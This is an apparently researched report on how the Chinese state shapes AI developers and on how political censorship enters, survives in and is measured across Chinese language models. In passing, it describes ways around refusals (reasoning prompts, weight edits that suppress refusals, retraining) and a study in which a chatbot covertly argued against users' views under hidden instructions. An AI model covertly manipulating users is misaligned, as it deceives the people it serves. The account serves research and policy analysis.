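The state can also restrict travel by the people who build the models. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before going abroad. China had long applied such limits to executives of state companies and to nuclear scientists. In September Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips. Newtalk noted that Bloomberg's unnamed sources did not describe a blanket ban or a rule covering every family.

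Public regulations in force since September 15, 2026 allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken rules, such as those on technology exports, in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) described the restrictions as sweeping. Their stated purpose is to keep knowledge in China. An official who decides whether a founder's children may travel could use that power to win a concession on a product, but the reports describe no such case.

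The state has also reversed a takeover. In April 2026 its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the American company Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Officials also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export law, according to the Reuters report *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Beijing could therefore still act against Manus after it moved abroad. Rules issued in June tightened control over foreign deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data.

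Regulators have also pressed companies to give up their foreign-registered parent companies, which many start-ups used to raise money abroad. StepFun, a Shanghai developer, dismantled its offshore structure in April 2026, and Moonshot was reportedly considering doing the same, as WireScreen noted. Chinese authorities have more control over any sale once the parent company is in China.

### The 2026 talks on overseas access

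In June and early July 2026, the commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Straits Times carried the Reuters account, which relied on three unnamed people. The talks covered closed and open-weight models, including some not yet released. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offense and limiting who could fund start-ups. Two of the sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model against China.

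On October 16, the commerce and science ministries publicly proposed milder controls in a draft revision of China's list of controlled technologies. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on "national key sensitive data" and from AI agents that serve national defense, core government work or key infrastructure, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Other technologies would need a license.

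Foreign customers could still use Chinese hosted services, because the draft covers running a model that contains restricted technology on overseas servers but not access through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also offers automatic licenses for open-source releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). These choices suggest that Beijing is more concerned about losing control of technology than about foreigners using it. The official explanation is that the revision is routine and not directed at any country, as Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported.

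The ministries took comments until November 15, but one part of the controls took effect on October 16. Since then, companies have had to register some technology transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). On October 22, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. Foreigners could already download DeepSeek's models, so the registration changed little for them. But officials now have a procedure they could make stricter, much as the CAC did with chatbot filings.

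### Is every Chinese developer an arm of the state?

The two House committees wrote in November 2026 that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". This is right in the sense that the party-state can fine these companies, stop their staff from leaving the country, block their sale and demand their data, and they have few ways to resist. That is enough to make them state-aligned developers. Calling a company an arm of the state goes further, because it implies that the company's ordinary decisions carry out state policy.

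The companies' conflicts with the government count against that larger claim. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for anticompetitive behavior. After the ride-hailing company DiDi listed its stock in New York, regulators investigated it, had its apps removed from app stores and forced it to delist. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, in September 2026 the CAC was looking into suspicions that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's best-known developers, had passed their users' prompts to Claude, which is made by the American company Anthropic. If they did, Beijing is unlikely to have ordered it. These cases show that the companies have aims of their own, but the Alibaba and DiDi cases also show that the government prevails when those aims conflict with its own.

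Parts of the state also sometimes disagree with each other, though the evidence is better for conflict between central and local government than for rivalry among ministries. Beijing planned to put data centers in western provinces where power is cheap, but many of the more than 500 projects proposed in 2023 and 2024 were elsewhere, as Wang reports. The planning agency has told local governments to avoid duplicate investments, with little effect so far. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High the Lead Investor is Far Away* (2024) describes a similar conflict in finance: Beijing wants more money to go to small technology firms, but lenders prefer safe, established ones. A developer with investors from several cities may have to satisfy officials who disagree.

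Commercial motives also explain much of what these companies do. Tencent has invested in DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun while building models that compete with theirs, which makes sense if it wants to profit whoever wins. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max a month after the draft export controls. Pressure from the commerce ministry could explain that decision, but so could a wish to make customers pay for its best model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the same draft, so there was probably no general order in force to keep the strongest models closed.

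## How political rules enter a model and what survives in open weights

A Chinese developer can apply political rules at four points: in the text it trains a model on, in post-training, in filters around the finished model, and in its monitoring of live use. On a hosted service, all four may apply to a question such as "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" Only the training text and post-training affect a copy that someone downloads and runs privately.

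### The training text

A model learns about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown from what people have written, and censors have been removing Chinese writing on the subject for decades. China Digital Times, an independent media organization, archives articles that have disappeared from the Chinese internet. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,965 of these to identify sensitive subjects. A model trained on today's Chinese websites will learn from few such articles and many official accounts.

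The remaining text also favors Beijing's vocabulary. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) examined 740,000 Chinese-language web documents. Passages about Taiwan in Simplified characters, the script of mainland China, used terms from Beijing's framing 3.7 times as often as those in Traditional characters, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong.

This difference may affect American models too. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, made by the US chip company NVIDIA, whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The model's probability of answering yes was 91% in Simplified characters, 6% in Traditional characters and 3% in English, even though the two Chinese versions had identical wording. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea produced no such gap. Web text may not be the only cause, because NVIDIA's post-training data included material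 generated with Chinese models.

Chinese developers are supposed to filter the text again, because the national standard has them check samples of their training data for banned content. They don't publish what they discard, so the effect of this second filtering is unknown.

Filtering does not remove the subject completely. R1, DeepSeek's January 2025 reasoning model, refused to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. But when Naseh and colleagues got R1 to reason before answering, it fully answered 98% of 10,030 political questions that it had previously censored. R1 had therefore learned enough to write about these subjects, though not necessarily accurately.

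### Post-training

In post-training, a developer can teach the model to refuse a question or to give an approved answer. R1 answered 97% of the questions in the collection with a stock statement favorable to China and refused the other 3%. When asked about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it said that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before answering, but it skipped that step in all these cases.

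Those percentages describe how R1 censors but don't measure how often it does, because the researchers kept only questions that it had censored. In a separate test, they had an OpenAI model write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored all 30 questions for 66 of the topics. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that led to a famine.

Some evidence suggests that post-training, and not just the training text, causes this kind of behavior. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 before and after post-training. Using only harmless material, the researchers trained the earlier version to match the later one's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. The match carried over to other subjects but broke down on politically sensitive questions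 about China. The same procedure produced no such breakdown in Meta's Llama 2. The experiment locates a change in Qwen's post-training, but it can't show what Alibaba intended.

Installing censorship takes very little data. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With ten of those answers, the model gave censored responses to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with thirty, 95.5%. When ten plain refusals were used instead, the rate was 98.5%. The model's scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed.

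However, the training was imprecise, as censorship spread from Taiwan to other political subjects and the model began to skip its reasoning on some science questions. Post-training can also work unevenly across languages. When the researchers translated their 10,030 questions, R1 censored almost all of them in Chinese, but only 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

### Filters on the question, the search and the answer

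A company that has to keep banned content off its service cannot rely on training alone, because the training data is too large to clean completely and users can often get around a model's refusals. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues give these reasons in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* for the service filters they found in five Chinese chatbots. They presented the study at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026.

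With help from experts on Chinese censorship, the researchers wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They asked every chatbot all 240 versions five times between March 9 and 16, 2025, with web search turned on. They also intercepted and decrypted the traffic between their own browser and each service to compare what the server sent with what appeared on the screen.

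The table shows how many of the 80 questions each service blocked at least once, and the stage at which it blocked most often.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Main stage of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | Answer (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | Answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | Answer (62%) |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | Question (74%) |
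| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | Question (89%) |

A service with a low count may still give evasive answers. The researchers counted only blocks by the filters, so the table would not include an evasive answer that came from Doubao's own training.

Input filters on DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 before the models could answer it, every time it was asked in simplified or traditional Chinese. The four services also blocked a question about the meaning of "May 35th", a code for June 4, the date of the killings. The input filters were very consistent because they checked the same text on each attempt.

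Filters on the answer were much less reliable. Across the five services, they caught 349 queries at least once, but only 29 of those on all five attempts. A model words its answer differently each time, and a filter reacts only if the answer contains something sensitive. For example, the harmless question of who leads China tended to make DeepSeek name Xi Jinping, which triggered the filter.

These filters also acted late. The server sent each answer in small pieces as the model wrote it, and the filter blocked the answer only after detecting a problem. In one test, Qwen's server sent a complete answer naming Xi as China's leader, and a content warning then replaced it on the user's screen. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the text that reached the user's machine before a block was, on average, nearly as long as an uncensored answer. Most users would never see this text, although part of it sometimes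 appeared briefly on the screen.

Web search also makes censorship harder, because it can bring in material that the developer kept out of training. Some search results came from Wikipedia and The New York Times, which the Great Firewall blocks in mainland China. Kimi, DeepSeek and Baidu-Chat sometimes retrieved search results and blocked the answer before it began, but only after the links had reached the user's machine.

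People outside China get these filters too. In tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, the researchers found the same blocking system as in their main experiment. The services have changed since March 2025, so the counts from that month are not a current ranking.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports DeepSeek's own general safety tests of its models with and without an external filter, which the paper calls a "risk control system". With the filter, R1's rate of unsafe answers fell from more than 20% to around 10%, but the share of requests rejected rose to about 25%. The tests covered many kinds of harm, so they don't show how many of the added rejections were political.

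### Monitoring live use

Monitoring helps a developer find what the other controls missed. The developer can then add a keyword, retrain the model or suspend the user. Ablove and colleagues found channels for usage data in the traffic they captured from all five services. Doubao's data included an internal risk code, which had one of four values in every blocked exchange. Qwen tagged questions it had let through with topics including "Politics", "Censorship" and "Core Socialist Values".

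The traffic does not show what the companies do with this information. Topic tags could help a censor find gaps, but they could equally help users organize their old chats. Monitoring also works mainly after the model has answered, when the user may already have read the answer.

### What a downloaded copy keeps

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that restrictions in a model's weights are present in every copy. R1 was the first model Naseh and colleagues knew of whose downloadable version included this kind of political censorship.

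A downloaded model can follow the official line more closely than the developer's own service does. Colville, Yang and colleagues compared two versions of Kimi K2 Thinking in *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency. They put the same questions to the open weights, without internet access, and to the chatbot on Moonshot's international website. The offline model repeated official positions on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The online chatbot gave more balanced answers on some of these subjects, drawing on sources such as Human Rights Watch, but it started to answer other questions and then refused.

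The researchers think web access explains most of the difference. If so, a company could improve the answers considerably by connecting the open weights to good sources, while a company running them offline would get mostly what the model learned in training.

Omissions are harder to spot than refusals or stock answers. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara looked for omissions by comparing R1's written reasoning with its final answers. They asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive. Twelve topics produced an error or a blank reply. On another 72, or 11%, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither problem occurred on any of the 20 comparison topics, such as the Maui wildfires.

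The researchers then gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency" and "objective" often appeared only in V3's version. R1 used "innovation" and "enhance" more often, and the researchers linked these words to the style of People's Daily, the CCP's newspaper. This part of the evidence is weak, because two models may word the same ideas differently for ordinary reasons, and "innovation" is common in policy discussions. V3 is also an imperfect standard, since it censored 13% of the questions in the *R1dacted* collection.

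The audit used DeepSeek's hosted programming interface, so it cannot fully separate the effects of the weights from those of the filters. An error message almost certainly came from a filter, and some of the 72 off-topic answers may have too. But the filters that Ablove and colleagues observed cut answers off or replaced them rather than rewording them, so subtle changes in wording more likely came from the model.

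R1 reasoned about nearly every topic in this audit but often skipped its reasoning in the earlier study by Naseh and colleagues. The choice of questions explains this difference better than the choice of models does. Many of the audit's topics were relatively mild, and it found no outright censorship on the environment or on science and technology. Qiu and colleagues suggested that the earlier study had tested smaller models distilled from R1, which might be stricter. That explanation is mistaken, because Naseh and colleagues also tested R1 itself and found almost no censorship in the distilled models.

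### Models that other companies build from Chinese ones

Many people will use Chinese models that other companies have adapted and rebranded. Two studies seem to disagree about whether the political content survives this adaptation.

Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that had built on Chinese weights, and found none completely free of information guidance. The Japanese company Abeja built a model on Qwen2.5. When a question used only the Japanese name for the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, the model answered that Japan controls them. Adding the Chinese name to the question changed the answer to say that the islands had been Chinese since ancient times. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, runs on DeepSeek-V3. It gave a balanced answer in English about Taiwan's history "as its own country", but gave Beijing's position when the question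 had a stray apostrophe in "its".

These are examples, not measured rates. The researchers asked each question three times and judged for themselves what counted as propaganda, so chance could explain some of the contrasts, including the one with the apostrophe. The report explains more convincingly why such content persists. Thorough retraining costs money and requires knowledge of Chinese politics, and most developers have little reason to pay for it.

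In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Semafor, July 29, 2026), Albergotti described the other study, by CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds distilled models for businesses. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher for a new model. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, DeepSeek's model responded that there was no evidence they existed, while the new model responded that the evidence showed they did. In Albergotti's view, the results undercut US officials' concern that Chinese open models will spread Chinese political ideas.

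CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla on the forum Hacker News, gave more detail in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. The company wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere. One pair matched the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the main political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the Chinese and non-Chinese subjects differed by 45 points. Every model that CTGT trained on DeepSeek's outputs stayed within one point of the model it started from.

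That starting model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and the training data dealt with finance and contained nothing politically sensitive about China. So the new model never had DeepSeek's censorship. Semafor's headline is misleading on this point, because the study is about whether censorship spreads and did not remove any.

Differences in starting weights and training largely remove the conflict between the Abeja and NurAI cases and the CTGT case. Abeja and NurAI started from Chinese weights and trained them further. *Inherited Weights* (2026) reports that such training usually changes only a small part of what the weights contain. CTGT started from American weights and copied a narrow skill. A business can therefore probably get a Chinese model's help with financial calculations without its political rules if it starts from a model that doesn't have them.

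The subject of the training data also matters. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models based on Qwen and Llama, using about 800,000 examples. When Naseh and colleagues asked these models their 10,030 questions, none censored more than 0.3% of them. Yet in an experiment by the same researchers, ten censored answers about Taiwan were enough to make a model censor most questions on the subject. A company that distills a general-purpose chatbot from a Chinese model would need to check the training data for censored answers.

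Filtering the training data might not stop a student model from inheriting its teacher's traits. The forum post *open distillation of hereditary traits 1* describes work in which traits passed from teacher to student even after researchers deleted every example that mentioned them. That work covered traits such as displays of negative emotion, not political censorship. The founder of CTGT expects hidden transfer to be most likely when the teacher and student share a lineage, and the company planned to test a Chinese teacher with a Qwen student next.

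The result also depends on whether researchers look for refusals or for framing. Volunteers often publish "uncensored" versions of open models, in which a small edit to the weights suppresses refusals. Ko compared Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with such a version of it. The edit removed every refusal on the events of 1989, including on the question about Tiananmen Square, so a test that counted only refusals would have found no censorship. But the edited model still used the government's names for the events as if they were its own, and still agreed, in both Chinese scripts and in English, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic.

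Retraining can remove more of the censorship, but it can also make answers less accurate. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about some 300 censored topics. The new version censored none of the 10,030 questions that Naseh and colleagues had collected. But in 58% of comparisons, an OpenAI model judged the answers that the original R1 gave after reasoning to be more accurate. In one case, Perplexity's version wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. This fits a warning in *Inherited Weights* that models learn most of their facts in pretraining, and that adding new ones later makes them more likely to invent things.

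Instructions can sometimes correct a political slant that remains after a model's weights are edited. Ko scored answers from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (the Taiwanese government's position). A four-sentence instruction at the start of each conversation raised the uncensored Qwen's score to between 0.93 and 0.97 in all three scripts, so the company running the model could override its default slant. But Ko knew what to correct, and a developer who had never asked the model about Taiwan would have no reason to write such an instruction.

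## What political tests of Chinese models find

Researchers who test models for political censorship have mostly measured refusals, answer length, factual errors and agreement with official talking points. Each of these measures can mislead if used alone.

Refusals are the easiest to count, because a program can search for phrases such as "I cannot". But models also refuse for reasons unrelated to Beijing. *Model Audit*, which puts the same political questions to models in Chinese and another language, recorded refusal rates of 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Judged by refusals alone, Google's model would look slightly more censored. Counting refusals also misses answers that repeat the Chinese government's official line.

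Measuring the length of answers can reveal omissions, though some models simply give short answers. Measuring accuracy requires an agreed correct answer, and an error may only mean that the model's training data included little on the subject. Counting talking points detects framing, but the result depends on who wrote the list. The count also misses the omission of an unwelcome fact unless the list includes that omission.

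Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* reports that the China Media Project got Alibaba's Qwen3 to write out guidelines for answering a question about China's international reputation. The model wrote that its answer should be "positive and constructive", but that it should be neutral about other countries. Models often give plausible but false accounts of how they work, so this is weak evidence that Alibaba wrote such rules, but the difference between countries still suggests a slant.

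### Nine models and 145 questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Jennifer Pan of Stanford University and Xu Xu of Princeton used the first three measures on nine models. A Stanford center that studies China's economy helped fund the work.

Researchers wrote 145 questions in June 2023, all in the form "Please tell me about ...". They drew the subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. The subjects ranged from the "Tank Man" of Tiananmen Square to George Orwell's novel *1984*. Each model received every question, in random order, in 100 separate conversations, though Baidu's Ernie Bot did not allow that many at each setting.

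Three of the four Chinese models dated from 2023: Ernie Bot, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, an early model from the company now called Z.ai. The fourth, DeepSeek, was tested in 2025. The other five models were American: two versions of Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The table shows the results for questions in Chinese.

| Model | Refused | Average length when it answered, in characters | Completely inaccurate |
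|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 337 | about 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 386 to 425 | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 244 to 251 | about 18% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 447 | about 8% |
| The five American models | 0 to 2.8% | 318 to 998 | 6 to 10% (OpenAI's models only) |

The Chinese and American models differed clearly in how often they refused to answer, but not on the other measures. Even excluding refusals, the Chinese models' answers were shorter on average, mostly because GPT-4o wrote nearly 1,000 characters per answer. DeepSeek's answers were about as long as GPT-4's. DeepSeek and Ernie Bot were much less accurate than the American models, while BaiChuan and ChatGLM were about as accurate. BaiChuan's low error rate probably overstates its accuracy, because it answered only 40% of the questions and so had fewer chances to be wrong.

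An answer counted as "completely inaccurate" if it lacked the key facts. An answer about the journalist Gao Yu, for example, had to mention her arrest. One Chinese model disputed that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Another answer described internet censorship as lawful management that creates "a clean space". A third described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. The first two sound like official statements, but the third could be an ordinary hallucination by a model with little information about him.

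BaiChuan most often refused questions about democracy movements, then those about Uyghurs, Tibetans and other ethnic issues, then those about protests. It rarely refused questions about Chinese leaders, policies or older history. The order was similar for the other Chinese models Pan and Xu tested.

### Explanations other than regulation

Chinese models might have produced these results even without pressure from regulators, because their developers train on different text, serve different customers and, in 2023, had less experience than OpenAI. Pan and Xu made three comparisons to test whether these differences could explain the results.

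The researchers first asked the questions in English, because the refusals should mostly disappear in English if Chinese-language training text were their only cause. Both Chinese and American models refused less often in English, but switching languages made much less difference than switching from a Chinese model to an American one.

Pan and Xu then looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the famine of 1959 to 1961 and China's law against domestic violence. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, so a general lack of ability cannot explain their refusals. The comparison is less useful for ruling out the possibility that the models were trained on too little text about the sensitive subjects. Pan and Xu confirmed that a subject was less sensitive by checking that Baidu, a censored search engine, had information about it, so the censored Chinese web would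 also contain plenty of training text about it. But a model trained on too little text about an event would probably make up an answer more often than it refused. Naseh and colleagues also showed that R1 can refuse a question it is able to answer.

The third comparison used release dates. The tested version of ChatGLM came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused least often of the four Chinese models. The American models changed little over the same period. This is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, but the evidence depends on a single model, and ChatGLM's university origins may also explain why it refused less.

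Pan and Xu warn that their observational study does not establish that regulation caused the censorship. Regulation is still the most likely main cause, because companies must show that a model refuses certain questions before they can offer it to the public. The study tested the models through programming interfaces instead of consumer apps, so its figures leave out some of what users would see, such as Ernie Bot deleting a whole conversation.

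### How CAISI scores agreement with the party line

CAISI asks a model open-ended questions and compares each answer with a list of CCP talking points. Its "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of those points that the answers match. Suppose a test has one question about Taiwan and one about Xinjiang, with four talking points for each. A model that repeats two of the points on Taiwan and none on Xinjiang scores 50% and 0%, for an average of 25%. On a longer test, a model could also score 25% by repeating one of the four points in every answer, or by repeating all four in a quarter of its answers and none in the rest.

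Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, close to the score of R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1. CAISI described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Kimi scored only 7% in English and even lower in Spanish and Arabic.

CAISI's earlier report, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that DeepSeek's echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" CCP narratives. The test used 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI later enlarged the question set, so the two reports' scores are not comparable. The center also has an interest in the outcome. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the DeepSeek report as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

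Newer models lack comparable scores. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro's abilities and cost in April 2026 but published no alignment score, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI covered only hacking. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, a former State Department official called US testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". The official wrote that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release but did not publish the results for months.

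The gap makes it hard to judge whether the models are becoming more censored. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, went too far in writing that ideological alignment with the CCP "is deepening with every new model". DeepSeek's early models did move that way. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers to 52% of sensitive questions in Chinese, and the original R1 to only 30%. R1-0528 then gave more stock answers than R1. But Kimi K2 Thinking, released about six months after R1-0528, scored about the same in Chinese.

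### Questions about other countries

Most tests ask about China, but *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, asked about 36 other countries, plus Taiwan. In April 2026, CEIAS put the same 40 questions about each to four Chinese models, first in English and then in Mandarin. The subjects ranged from cuisine to press freedom and the war in Ukraine. Claude scored each answer from 0 (any mention of China was relevant) to 3 (the answer barely addressed the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric).

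When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with a sentence about Australia and then praised China's peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party". Questions about political opposition in other countries often had a similar effect. Whether the country was friendly to China made little difference, so the topic seems to trigger the behavior.

In English, 551 answers scored 2 or 3, which is just under 10% of the 5,760 answers about countries other than Taiwan. The rate was much higher for the ten most affected topics:

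| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

Qwen rarely brought up China when answering questions about other countries, but it brought up China or gave a censored answer for 97.5% of the questions about Taiwan. It began its answer to a question about Taiwanese food by stating that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China".

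The test has several weaknesses, which CEIAS mostly acknowledges. An AI model scored the answers, and each model got each question only once per language. The requests also passed through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to various hosting companies, which may add their own instructions. The scores measure how often China displaced the subject of a question, not whether the rest of the answer was true.

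Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service tested DeepSeek for its annual security report, published in February 2026. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, by independent researcher Sarah Cook in her newsletter, underreportedchina, describes the results. When asked about the killings of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, DeepSeek vaguely acknowledged international concern and added that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue". It also vouched for the safety of Chinese technology without mentioning known cases of hacking. Its answers about Estonia became more evasive as the questions approached the present. An intelligence service whose job is to warn of foreign threats chose these examples, which show that the behavior exists but not how common it is.

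Policy Genome, a non-profit, asked six models from several countries, including DeepSeek, only seven questions about the war in Ukraine. Cook reported for CEPA, a policy institute, that DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, while several in Russian supported Kremlin talking points or included misleading details. Russian-language propaganda absorbed from the web explains this pattern better than orders from Beijing, which would presumably apply in English too. According to underreportedchina, both this audit and the Estonian tests received government or European Union money.

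### A benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty

Ko, the Taiwanese legislator who studied edited versions of Qwen, had earlier tested 17 models for *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026). Each model was asked ten questions about Taiwan, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", once in English and once in Traditional Chinese. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's self-government and avoid a list of phrases that Beijing uses.

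All six Chinese models failed the benchmark. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max passed none of the ten questions in Chinese or English, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed all ten in both languages. But Mistral Large 3, a French model, passed four in Chinese and three in English, fewer than the Chinese model MiniMax M2, which passed five in Chinese and six in English.

The criteria for passing reflect the Taiwanese side of a dispute, so an answer that neutrally described Beijing's "One China principle" could fail just for using the phrase. Ko also did most of the scoring and used Claude Opus 4.5, one of the tested models, as a research assistant.

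DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English. Ko suggests that Chinese developers may tune their models' English answers as propaganda for foreigners, but calls this speculative, and the evidence for it is weak. The model passed four questions only in Chinese and none only in English. If each difference were equally likely to favor either language, all four would favor the same one an eighth of the time. Ko reports a barely significant result, but the test used is unreliable for so few differences. Kimi and Qwen 2.5 each differed by a single question, and MiniMax did slightly better in English. The paper also reports language bias in 15 of the 17 models, though three of those 15 passed the same number of questions in both languages.

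### Why the tests disagree about English

How much censorship English speakers encounter matters to most users outside China, and on this the results conflict.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked five Chinese chatbots about ten false claims that served Beijing's interests. In English, they repeated the false claim 40% of the time and gave no real answer another 20%, for a combined failure rate of 60%, compared with 67% in Mandarin. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts, likewise found almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. But CAISI and CEIAS found much less slant in English than in Chinese. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which compared 7,200 answers from R1 and an OpenAI model, also found differences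 between languages.

The percentages measure different things. NewsGuard chose false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts were already spreading, and counted every failure to correct one. CAISI averaged over many talking points, most of which a model might have no reason to mention. A model could therefore fail 60% of NewsGuard's questions and still score 7% on CAISI's test.

Filters may explain why the size of the language gap varies. When Ablove and colleagues tested DeepSeek's filters, they blocked almost as many questions in English as in Chinese, so a filter can make a chatbot behave similarly in both languages. Without the filter, only the effects of training remain, which often vary by language. Pan and Xu's results fit this explanation less well, because they found substantial refusals in English through programming interfaces.

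English speakers probably get milder answers than Chinese speakers on many subjects, especially when they use Kimi or GLM without the developer's filters. This difference probably doesn't extend to Taiwan or to false claims that Chinese state media is actively promoting.

NewsGuard's comparison with Western chatbots was weaker than its headline figures suggest. According to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*, NewsGuard tested ten Western chatbots on only two of the ten claims, and they rejected both in nearly every case. Mediaweek's *Study: Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time in a later NewsGuard audit. The selection of chatbots had changed, so the fall from 60% does not show that they had improved. Western models also have slants, which these tests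 were not designed to find.

### Whether slanted answers change minds

A biased answer may have little effect if the user ignores it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using a chatbot that people used for everyday tasks. The chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, but the experiment was not about China. The 3,160 participants, all registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, first used the chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

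Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which was within the margin of error. A single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was statistically detectable but about a tenth as large as the open one.

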